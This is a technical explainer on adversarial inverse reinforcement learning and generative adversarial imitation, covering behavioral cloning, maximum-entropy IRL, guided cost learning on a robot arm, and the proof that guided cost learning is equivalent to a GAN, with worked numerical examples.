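# Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Generative Adversarial Imitation

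## Learning from demonstrations and the idea of a discriminator

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to behave like an expert by setting it against a classifier, called the discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that a sample of behavior came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with this probability, and training alternates between improving the agent and the discriminator. The approach combines inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, with generative adversarial networks, best known for producing realistic images. Its two standard algorithms are GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), and AIRL, introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017).

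These methods are useful when demonstrating a task is easier than specifying a reward function for it. Most people can drive, but few could write a formula that ranks all the ways of driving across a city. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even putting a peg in a hole requires a non-trivial reward function when the robot has only camera images as input.

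### A small navigation problem

Suppose a driver has to get from a depot, A, to a customer at B. A direct road takes four minutes. Another road reaches a junction, C, in one minute, and from there the driver can take a bridge to B in three minutes or a tunnel in four.

The driver's position is the state, s, and the choice of road is the action, a. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics describe how each action changes the state. In this town they are deterministic because each road always leads to the same place, but they would be random if the roads were icy and the same turn of the wheel could have different results. A trajectory, τ, is the whole sequence of states and actions, such as (A, road to C, C, bridge, B).

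A reward is a number that the agent tries to maximize, and a cost is its negative. Here each minute has a cost of 1. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the trip over the bridge has a return of −1 − 0.9 × 3 = −3.7. With γ = 1, which the rest of the example uses, the bridge and the direct road both have a return of −4, and the tunnel has a return of −5. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, so it may use the direct road or the bridge but never the tunnel.

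The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. A driver at C who picks the bridge and the tunnel equally often has an average return of −3.5 from there, so the bridge has an advantage of 0.5 and the tunnel has an advantage of −0.5. The states, actions, dynamics, reward, discount and starting point together make up a Markov decision process. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent receives the reward and finds a good policy by acting, whereas in imitation learning the reward is hidden and the learner has only the expert's trajectories.

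### Copying actions, and how errors compound

Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to use those trajectories. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each state as the input and the expert's action as the correct label. When the policy runs, one wrong turn takes the car into a street the expert never used. The data contain no examples from that street, so a second mistake becomes more likely than the first.

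Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound for cloned policies. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and the cost of each step is at most 1, then its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the excess can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. The bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach this quadratic growth. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the learner's own policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. This requires the expert to remain available during training, but the excess cost grows only linearly in T, provided the expert could recover quickly from a wrong action.

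In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that a longer horizon need not worsen the performance of behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss. They assume that total reward stays within a fixed range, that the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, and that the policy class contains the expert's policy. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, their cloned policies did no worse as the horizon grew.

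That result depends heavily on the assumption about the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the policy class cannot represent the expert, any objective in the style of next-token prediction must amplify error at least in proportion to sequence length. In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning also got markedly worse as the horizon grew, and a mismatch between the policy class and the expert seemed to be a more basic cause than a shortage of data.

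Compounding error is worse for robots because their actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems with a smooth, deterministic expert and dynamics in which disturbances die out on their own. On these problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from expert data makes larger errors in use than on the expert's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. More complex policies can escape this bound, such as diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise step by step, or policies that commit to several actions at a time, which is called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that predicting actions from past states reduces compounding error as much as chunking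 does, without shortening the horizon, so chunking does not help just by leaving fewer decisions to get wrong.

Ho and Ermon argue that inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it learns a cost that ranks entire trajectories, whereas cloning fits one decision at a time. But the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot interact further with the environment. This suggests that much of the protection comes from letting the agent run its own policy, drift off course and receive a score for where it ends up. An agent can benefit from this even if the score reflects little of what the expert wanted, so good imitation is weak evidence that a method has found the expert's reward.

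### Why many rewards explain the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from the demonstrations and then optimizes it. This is useful because the reward can still apply when circumstances change. If a bridge on an expert driver's usual route closes, a planner that minimizes travel time can find a new route, while a policy cloned from the driver still heads for the bridge.

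In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since it makes every policy optimal. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Other rewards differ only in places the expert never went. If a driver never goes to the northern suburbs, for example, we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the driver dislikes them or has never had a customer there.

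Reward shaping creates an ambiguity that matters especially for adversarial methods. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. In the town, let Φ be 10 at C and 0 at A and B. The reward for the road to C rises by 10, and the reward for either road out of C falls by 10. The reward for the direct road doesn't change, so all three routes keep their old totals. In general, the added terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving only the potentials at its two ends. If the potential at the end is zero, the totals for all routes from the same start shift by the same amount.

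*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) proved that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other transformation is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. An IRL algorithm might therefore return the shaped reward, and a reader would conclude that the driver likes visiting C.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even with infinitely many demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) analyzes when this ambiguity matters. It doesn't matter for a given application if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy there. A shaped reward meets this condition in the environment where the expert acted but may not meet it once the dynamics change, which is the problem AIRL addresses.

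### The maximum-entropy model

Real experts also make mistakes. A driver who takes the tunnel one day in six is not optimal under any sensible reward for the town, and a method that assumes optimality has no good way to use that day's data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption with a probability model. They looked for a distribution over routes that matches the expert's average behavior on chosen features, such as miles of highway or number of left turns, and otherwise has the highest possible entropy, so that it expresses no further preference. For deterministic dynamics the answer is

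p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,

where c(τ) is the total cost of the trajectory and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over all trajectories. In the town the costs are 4, 4 and 5, which gives Z ≈ 0.043 and probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Each extra minute divides a route's probability by e, about 2.7.

Because Z sums over whole routes, routes of equal cost are equally likely. If the tunnel were as quick as the bridge, each of the three routes would have probability 1/3. A model that chose at random between equally good roads at each junction would instead give the direct road 1/2 and the other two routes 1/4 each, only because those two share a first step.

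When the dynamics are random, the obvious extension of the formula multiplies it by the probability of the chance events along the trajectory. Gleave and Toyer show that the resulting model predicts that the expert will gamble, because a high enough return can make up for any odds, however poor. The usual fix, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

In the Boltzmann distribution from physics, states with lower energy are more likely. Machine-learning researchers call any model of this form an energy-based model, and Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) note in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case in which cost plays the role of energy. Fitting the cost by maximum likelihood means minimizing the average cost of the demonstrations plus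 log Z. The log Z term prevents a learner from improving its score indefinitely by lowering every cost, because lowering all costs by the same amount raises log Z by that amount, so only relative costs matter.

Z also accounts for most of the computation. The town has three routes, but an agent with four choices at each of 50 steps has 4^50 action sequences, about 10^30. Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming to avoid listing every route, working backward from the destination over a map of Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments. This method requires a finite set of states and known dynamics. A robot arm has neither, so Z becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly, and guided cost learning estimates it from sampled trajectories.

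The Pittsburgh study, which used over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers, also learned a reward that people can interpret. Given the start and end of unseen trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The model's cost function was a weighted sum of 22 road and turn features, so the researchers could express the drivers' penalty for a turn or a mile of local road as a number of seconds. The neural networks in later methods can't be interpreted this way.

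### From a classifier to a reward

Adversarial methods compare the expert and the agent as distributions, and they draw on four standard quantities:

- The occupancy measure, ρ(s,a), is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair.
- Policy entropy is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) along a trajectory, and it is larger the more the policy randomizes.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p; it is zero only if the two match, and swapping them generally changes it.
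- The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their midpoint, (p + q)/2, and so treats the two alike.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. The generator network turns random noise into samples such as images, and the discriminator network estimates the probability D(x) that a sample x is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The discriminator is trained to maximize the average of log D(x) over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones, while the generator is trained to minimize the same sum.

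The best possible discriminator has a simple form. Let p(x) be the density of real samples at a point x and q(x) the density of generated ones. The contribution of x to the objective is p log D + q log(1 − D). Its derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when p(1 − D) = qD, so

D = p / (p + q).

With this D, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. The generator therefore does best by matching the data distribution exactly, at which point D is 1/2 everywhere. Training is messier in practice because neither network reaches its optimum at each step. Early on, D can also reject fakes so confidently that log(1 − D) goes flat and gives the generator little to learn from, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training the generator to maximize log D instead.

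For imitation, the expert's state-action pairs replace the real images and the agent's policy replaces the generator. An image generator learns from gradients passed back through the discriminator. An agent's samples also depend on dynamics it does not know, and gradients cannot be passed back through these, so the algorithm turns the discriminator's output into a reward and trains the policy with reinforcement learning. A common choice of reward is the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(p/q) for the optimal discriminator.

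Suppose that at some state-action pair the expert's density is p = 0.3 and the agent's is q = 0.1. Then D = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the reward, which is the log-odds of D, is log 3, or about 1.10. Because the reward is positive, the agent learns to visit that pair more often. Once q reaches 0.3, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero. If the agent overshoots to q = 0.6, D falls to 1/3 and the reward to about −0.69, even though p is still 0.3.

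A discriminator's output depends on the agent being trained, whereas an expert's preferences, such as a taxi driver's dislike of left turns, do not. Fu and colleagues object to GAIL's discriminator for this reason. At the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so it is unsuitable as a reward. They and others have tried to build discriminators with a part that keeps its meaning after training ends. Does a reward taken from such a classifier describe the expert's goal, or is it only a signal that works during its own training run?

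## Guided cost learning on a robot arm

Guided cost learning trains a neural-network cost and a robot's controller (its policy) together, with no explicit classifier. Finn, Levine and Abbeel developed it for robot arms in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). They also tested the finished cost separately from the controller, so their results are direct evidence on whether a learned reward is useful after the training run that produced it. A proof later that year showed that the method is equivalent to training a certain kind of GAN.

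### What earlier methods could not do

The dynamic programming of Ziebart and colleagues requires known dynamics. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) removed that requirement in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method runs a fixed policy, such as choosing actions uniformly at random, and reweights the resulting trajectories to estimate how the reward should change. They tried it on ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. With 10 human demonstrations and 1,000 sampled trajectories, it learned a reward good enough for a simulated player to catch the ball every time. But the reward was a weighted sum of 29 hand-made features, each repeated over ten time windows. One feature was whether the ball was in the cup, so much of the goal was already specified before learning began.

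Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues applied path integral IRL to robot grasping in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013). The method draws its samples near the demonstrations and learns weights on given features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (2011), Aghasadeghi and Bretl started with 50 trajectories around a single demonstration, then repeatedly added the trajectory that was optimal under the current cost. The idea of adapting the samples to the cost is therefore older than guided cost learning, but Aghasadeghi and Bretl tried it only on a simulated point mass with known dynamics.

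Samples taken close to good behavior may include few informative examples of bad behavior. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) retested a 2010 version of path integral IRL with 20 noisy copies of the demonstration. The learned cost did not keep a point mass away from obstacles, and it left a simulated seven-joint arm mostly still. Their own method generates samples with an optimal-control solver. Some of these samples went straight through the obstacles, so the learned cost penalized such paths. The method needed only 14 samples for the arm. Sampling may not be the only cause of the earlier failures, however, because Mehrdad and colleagues attribute them to two conflicting features, one drawing the motion toward the goal and the other toward the starting point.

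### Estimating Z from samples

Importance sampling estimates the partition function without listing every trajectory. It draws trajectories from a distribution q whose density is known, and relies on the identity

Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ = E_q[ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ) ].

The average of exp(−c)/q over the samples therefore approximates Z. Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory.

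In the town with three routes, the costs are 4, 4 and 5, and Z is about 0.043. Suppose the sampler takes the tunnel 90% of the time and each of the other routes 5% of the time. A tunnel trip then has a weight of e^−5/0.9, about 0.007, and a trip by either other route has a weight of e^−4/0.05, about 0.37. The average weight approaches Z as the number of samples grows, but there is a 35% chance that ten samples are all tunnel trips, which would make the estimate about a sixth of the true value. Without the division by q, the estimate would be wrong even with infinitely many samples, since the tunnel would make up 77% of the total when its real share is 16%.

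The ideal sampler chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(−c), here 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Every weight then equals Z, so one sample is enough to find it. But computing these probabilities requires Z, and they change whenever the cost does.

The problem is much harder on a robot. A five-second motion of a seven-joint arm, controlled 20 times a second, consists of 700 torque values. In the lecture course *Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Shkurti warns that a single weight may dominate the estimate when the sampler and the target differ in a high-dimensional space, and that the estimate is biased if the sampler never draws from some region. A fixed sampler has little chance of avoiding both problems.

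Finn, Levine and Abbeel used the robot's controller as the sampler and kept training it on the current cost. At its optimum, a controller that minimizes expected cost minus entropy samples from the ideal distribution. The controller doesn't have to reach that optimum, because the weights correct for the remaining mismatch.

Putting this estimate into the maximum-entropy loss gives

average cost of the demonstrations + log( average of exp(−c)/q over the samples ).

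Each gradient step lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples in proportion to their weights. The increase is largest for low-cost trajectories that the controller seldom produces.

The same estimate now appears in work on language models. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for each token, or word fragment, in a model's reasoning, using the model being trained as the sampler. Its rewards did better than those of competing methods on mathematics and coding benchmarks. The algorithm also checks whether each final answer is correct and computes importance weights for the wrong ones, so it uses information beyond the expert's examples.

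The loss contains the log of an average, which does not split into separate terms for each observation, so training tends to need large batches collected in advance. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) replace the loss with an upper bound that they can update after each new expert action, aiming to infer an opponent's goals in real time.

### The training loop

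The controller starts out either random or fitted to the demonstrations. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the controller on the robot and record a few trajectories. The simulated experiments used five per round.
2. Add these to the samples from earlier rounds and update the cost network.
3. Improve the controller on the new cost, using the latest trajectories.

Many earlier IRL methods solved the whole control problem again for each candidate cost function, which is impractical on a physical robot. Guided cost learning instead improves the controller one optimization step at a time while learning the cost function.

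The third step uses an earlier method by Levine and Abbeel, which fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step and computes the best linear controller for that model. The linear model is accurate only near the recorded trajectories, so the method limits how far the new controller can move from the old one, as measured by KL divergence. This limit also keeps the controller from adapting too early to a poor cost function.

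By the later rounds, the samples come from many different controllers. A trajectory that is rare under the latest controller may have been common under the first, so the algorithm divides by the average of all the controllers' densities.

Guided cost learning also adds the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Suppose the town's expert always takes the bridge and a small batch of samples contains only tunnel trips. Without the demonstrations, the network can lower the cost of the bridge forever, because the estimate of Z doesn't include the bridge and so doesn't rise. Finn and colleagues report that the loss often became unbounded in this way. Once the bridge trips are in the batch, lowering their cost raises the estimate of Z, which stops the loss from falling without limit. In the paper on GANs, Finn and colleagues give the related reason that demonstrations have low cost by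 design, so including them covers trajectories that contribute most to Z and that an untrained controller might miss.

Weighting the demonstrations requires their probability density, but nobody knows the true distribution of a human demonstrator's motions. Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimated it by fitting a single Gaussian to the demonstrations. They tested this estimate with 40 demonstrations on a simulated point mass whose true trajectory distribution they knew. The KL divergence from the learned trajectories to the true ones, summed over 100 time steps, was about 231 with the correct weights and 273 with the Gaussian estimate. Without weights, the method found roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated the variation around it. Without the entropy term, the variation disappeared. Because the test compared trajectories, it shows only that the learned cost reproduces the behavior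 in the setting where it was learned, which many different costs could do.

### Two regularizers

The cost network takes the robot's state as input and has thousands of parameters, so a few dozen demonstrations leave it badly underdetermined. Finn, Levine and Abbeel added two penalties to the loss.

The first favors a cost that changes at a steady rate along a trajectory. It adds up the squared changes in slope:

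Σ [ (c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1})) ]².

Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 at successive moments incur no penalty. Costs of 10, 9, 4 and 4 incur a penalty of 41, because the slope changes by −4 and then by 5. Smooth costs are easier for a controller to optimize, and sudden jumps often indicate overfitting.

The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and encourages the cost to fall as the expert gets closer to finishing:

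Σ [ max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1) ]².

The stated aim is a strict decrease at every step, although the printed formula penalizes only increases of more than 1. The penalty suits tasks with a definite end, such as putting a plate in a rack, but would make little sense for walking.

In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the smoothness penalty improved results in all four settings tested, and the progress penalty improved them in three. Without the smoothness penalty, the arm failed to insert the peg. Both penalties encode the researchers' assumptions about what a task looks like, so the learned cost reflects those assumptions as well as the demonstrations. A cost that falls steadily toward the end of the motion may be tracking progress through the motion rather than anything the expert cared about.

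### Simulated tasks

The three simulated tasks were steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 centimeters deep with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on a known cost. To make the comparison fair, Finn, Levine and Abbeel also used neural-network costs for relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, and tried background samples from either random exploration or a controller fitted to the demonstrations.

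Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than the other two methods. Giving those methods more samples mostly did not help, because the new samples came from the same distribution as the old ones. This is the paper's best evidence that adapting the sampler matters, since all three methods had a flexible cost function.

### Plates and almonds

The physical experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People demonstrated each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. The main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, while the appendix lists 20 for the plates and 30 for the almonds.

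In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. With a hand-written cost function, the robot had moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The demonstrations covered nine positions along the rack, and training used a tenth position that lay among them. An attempt succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

In the second task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another. It had to find the target cup from camera images, which a separately trained network reduced to a few feature points. Success here means the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

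| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller trained alongside the cost | New controller optimized on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

With an affine cost, which lacked the learned nonlinear features, the robot got no almonds into the cup, so the pouring task needed a neural network. Guided cost learning outperformed relative entropy IRL even though it used fewer samples on both tasks, including 90 against 100 for the plates.

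### Why the cost did worse than its controller

On average, the controller trained alongside the cost landed nearly 13 of the 15 almonds, and a new controller optimized on the finished cost landed about five. Later work applied this kind of retraining test to discriminator rewards.

Finn and colleagues attribute the gap to the learned cost being local. It was trained on samples from around the demonstrations and the controller's own attempts, so it explains the demonstrations only in that region. A new controller starting from scratch can move outside it, where the cost may be low for no good reason. Joint training tends to correct such mistakes. If the controller finds a useless motion with low cost, such as tipping the cup too early, that motion enters the samples and the next update raises its cost. This correction stops once the cost is frozen.

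"Guided Cost Learning" also suggests that running the full procedure on a new cup position gives the algorithm information about task variation that the demonstrations only partly cover. For the hardest tasks, it recommends keeping the controller and discarding the cost. This works for imitation but gives up the reusable reward, which is the main attraction of IRL.

The plate task did not have this problem, and the cost's inputs are a likely reason. They were the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target slot, so they were much the same for a new slot as for an old one, whereas in the almond task the network had to infer the cup's location from visual features. The 100% result on the plates may therefore be due as much to convenient coordinates as to the learned cost.

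The paper's reviewers at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, noticed the issue. One wrote that policy learning seemed "forced into the formulation" and asked whether adding a nonlinear cost to the older methods would work as well. The simulated comparison answers much of that question. The same reviewer asked for a scientific justification for keeping the policy when the cost fails, and asked whether the result would recur on other problems. The published paper's explanation of the gap is still a hypothesis, and the gap comes from one task with two cup positions.

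Another reviewer wondered whether alternating between cost and policy updates could trap both in a poor local solution. A third objected to the word "deep" in the title because the networks had only two hidden layers. Finn, Levine and Abbeel proposed training on successive new versions of a task until the cost worked in unfamiliar states, but left that experiment to future work.

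## Why guided cost learning is equivalent to training a GAN

Guided cost learning and GANs both alternate between improving a function that scores samples and improving the source of the samples. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Finn matches trajectories to generated samples, the policy to the generator, and the reward to the discriminator. Although guided cost learning fits its cost by maximum likelihood and has no classifier, Finn and colleagues proved that it is exactly a GAN whose discriminator has a particular form.

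### A discriminator that contains the policy's density

The best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the expert's density and q is the generator's. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this ratio as a whole, because most image generators produce samples without computing their densities. But when the generator is a policy, q can be computed. If the dynamics are deterministic, the density of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities.

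Finn and colleagues therefore put the known value of q into the discriminator and use the maximum-entropy model in place of p:

D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

Training adjusts the cost network c and the number Z, which starts as an ordinary parameter with no guarantee of being the partition function. The log-odds of this discriminator are

log D − log(1 − D) = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

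In code, this is a small change to a standard classifier. The network outputs −c, a trainable bias represents −log Z, and the program subtracts log q from their sum before converting the result into a probability.

Suppose there are only three possible trajectories, with costs of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy picks each one a third of the time. Then Z = 1 + e^−1 + e^−2, or about 1.50.

| Cost | Model's probability | Policy's probability | D | Log-odds |
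|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 | −1.31 |

Because q is uniform here, the log-odds fall by exactly 1 for each extra unit of cost.

Noise-contrastive estimation used this form of classifier in 2010, before the proof. It fits a model of data by using the model to tell real samples from noise of known density, and *f-GAN* (2016) describes it as a GAN with a fixed generator. Noise-contrastive estimation works poorly when the noise looks nothing like the data, because the model then has little to learn. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) considers the opposite extreme, where the noise comes from a fresh copy of the model at every step. The expected gradient is then half the maximum-likelihood gradient, so classification and maximum likelihood move the model in the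 same direction. Guided cost learning can't sample from its model directly, so it samples from its policy instead.

### The three steps of the proof

Training data for the discriminator are half demonstrations and half policy samples. Call their true density μ = ½p + ½q. The discriminator's own estimate of that density is

m(τ) = ½ exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ).

Writing E_p for an average over the expert's trajectories, and likewise for q and μ, the classification loss is −E_p[log D] − E_q[log(1 − D)]. Substituting the special form of D turns it into

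log Z + E_p[c] + 2 E_μ[log m] − E_q[log q] + a constant.

**The best Z is an importance-sampling estimate.** Only log Z and the term with m depend on Z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Z = E_μ[ exp(−c)/m ].

Guided cost learning uses this estimate when it mixes demonstrations into its samples, with the current model in place of the demonstrations' unknown density. Z appears on both sides because m contains it. In the example, if the expert's frequencies match the model's and Z starts at 3, the right-hand side gives 2.12. Substituting 2.12 for Z gives 1.80, and repeating this approaches the correct value of 1.50. Ordinary gradient descent on the classifier's bias finds the same value without computing a partition function.

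**The cost receives the same gradient.** Let ∂c be the change in a trajectory's cost when one parameter of the network changes. The gradient of the classification loss is

E_p[∂c] − E_μ[ (exp(−c)/Z) ∂c / m ].

Guided cost learning minimizes E_p[c] + log E_μ[exp(−c)/m]. Differentiating the logarithm divides by the average inside it, which equals Z by the previous step. The gradient is therefore identical to that of the discriminator loss.

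GAN training is equivalent to optimizing guided cost learning's sampled objective, which equals the true maximum-entropy objective only if m is the correct density of the mixture. Suppose the expert takes the three trajectories with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the learned costs are still 0, 1 and 2. The classifier's best Z is then about 1.30 instead of 1.50. Its gradients for the three costs are −0.08, 0.01 and 0.07, whereas exact maximum likelihood would give −0.17, 0.06 and 0.11. The signs agree, so training still raises the first cost and lowers the other two. The discrepancy disappears as the model approaches the data distribution.

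**The policy minimizes expected cost minus entropy.** Finn and colleagues add together the two generator losses from the original GAN paper, log(1 − D) and −log D, which makes the generator's loss the negative of the log-odds:

E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[c] + E_q[log q] + log Z.

The middle term is the policy's negative entropy, and log Z is constant while the policy trains. Dropping log Z leaves the controller's objective in guided cost learning. The full expression, including log Z, is the KL divergence from q to the model.

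In the example, the uniform policy has an expected cost of 1 and an entropy of 1.10, so its loss is 1 − 1.10 + 0.41 = 0.31. A policy that always takes the lowest-cost trajectory has zero expected cost and zero entropy, so its loss is higher, at 0.41. The loss reaches zero only when the policy matches the model's probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Why the cost outlasts the contest

An ordinary discriminator ends training with an output of 1/2 everywhere. So does this one, but it contains a cost that need not go flat. The discriminator is optimal when exp(−c)/Z equals p, which means

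c(τ) = −log p(τ) − log Z.

The cost no longer depends on the policy's density, because the log q term offsets any change in the policy. If the policy in the example changes its probabilities to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the best D changes to 0.87, 0.55 and 0.11, but the costs are still 0, 1 and 2. If the policy matches the expert, all three values of D become 1/2, and the costs stay the same. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence may make training more stable, since a better policy does not require a different cost.

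The result holds at the optimum, with unlimited data. During training, the policy determines which trajectories the classifier is trained on, and the loss does not constrain the cost in regions that neither the expert nor the policy visits. This is consistent with the almond-pouring result, in which a learned cost worked well for the controller trained with it but poorly for a new one.

Even at a perfect optimum, training recovers only the logarithm of how often the expert takes each whole trajectory, not how to divide a trajectory's cost among its steps. Reward shaping in the example town leaves every route's total unchanged, so no discriminator over whole trajectories can detect it. The proof shows that the cost can still be used after training ends, but not that it captures the expert's aims well enough to guide behavior in a changed town.

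### Why not fit the policy directly?

If q can be computed, a simpler option is behavioral cloning, which maximizes the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training can still do better when the policy is too simple to represent everything the expert does.

Suppose an expert steers around a tree, passing on the left and right equally often, and a policy can only choose its direction from a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood has to give both sides a reasonable probability, so it centers the curve on the tree. A policy that minimizes cost minus entropy can do better by settling on one side, which loses variety but avoids the high cost of hitting the tree. This works only if the cost network is flexible enough to give both sides a low cost and the tree a high one.

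Goodfellow had shown that in the standard GAN game, no discriminator can make the generator's expected gradient match the maximum-likelihood gradient. The equivalence is consistent with this result because guided cost learning uses maximum likelihood to train the cost and trains the policy on a different objective.

### What the proof assumes

The policy's density must be available, which rules out the usual GAN generator that turns noise into an image. Finn and colleagues also treat the estimate m as a constant when they differentiate guided cost learning's objective, even though m contains both c and Z. They justify this by noting that m is used only to compute the importance weights for the samples in an estimate of Z. Goodfellow's result likewise requires the copied model to stay fixed during differentiation, even though it is momentarily identical to the model being trained.

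The formula for D assumes deterministic dynamics. In a footnote, Finn and colleagues say that the analysis largely carries over to random dynamics, because the transition probabilities appear in both the model and q and cancel in the ratio. Computing D therefore doesn't require knowing the dynamics. But under random dynamics, the model still predicts that the expert will gamble, so Gleave and Toyer consider it well-founded only for deterministic environments.

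In their example, an agent can take a safe two-step path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The model assumes the agent can choose to make the shortcut succeed, for a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69). With strong enough discounting, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. Using a discriminator built on this model would therefore lead to wrong conclusions about a cautious expert's preferences.

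Matching gradients do not guarantee that training converges, either. Goodfellow pointed out that the convergence argument for GANs relies on optimizing over probability distributions directly. With neural networks the problem is no longer convex, and alternating updates might oscillate. Guided cost learning shares this risk because it is equivalent to training a GAN.

Gleave and Toyer reach a similar conclusion about a later version that classifies single state-action pairs. They prove that its discriminator gradient is proportional to the maximum-entropy gradient if the learned function is the advantage function of some reward and the policy is optimal for that reward. These conditions are not guaranteed to hold at any point during training, so they describe the theorem as intuition for why the method often works.

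The 2016 paper is entirely theoretical. When Fu and colleagues ran the trajectory-level algorithm, which they named GAN-GCL, it performed poorly.

### Training energy-based models

The proof also holds when the samples are not trajectories. If x is an image and E(x) is its energy, the same discriminator trains an energy-based model, with the generator providing samples for estimating Z. The usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes many small random moves and can take extremely long to move between clusters of likely images.

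In *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, Kim and Bengio (2016) had already trained an energy function against a generator. They did not have the generator's density, so they treated its samples as if they came from the energy model and did not weight them. This is correct only once the generator matches the model. In the three-trajectory example, suppose the costs are already correct but the generator is still uniform. The unweighted gradients are 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24, so the update lowers the first cost and raises the other two, moving all three away from their correct values. The weighted gradients are zero. Finn and colleagues therefore present their estimate of Z as an improvement that doesn't require a good generator. They call it unbiased, though strictly this is true only if the weights use the correct density for the real data.

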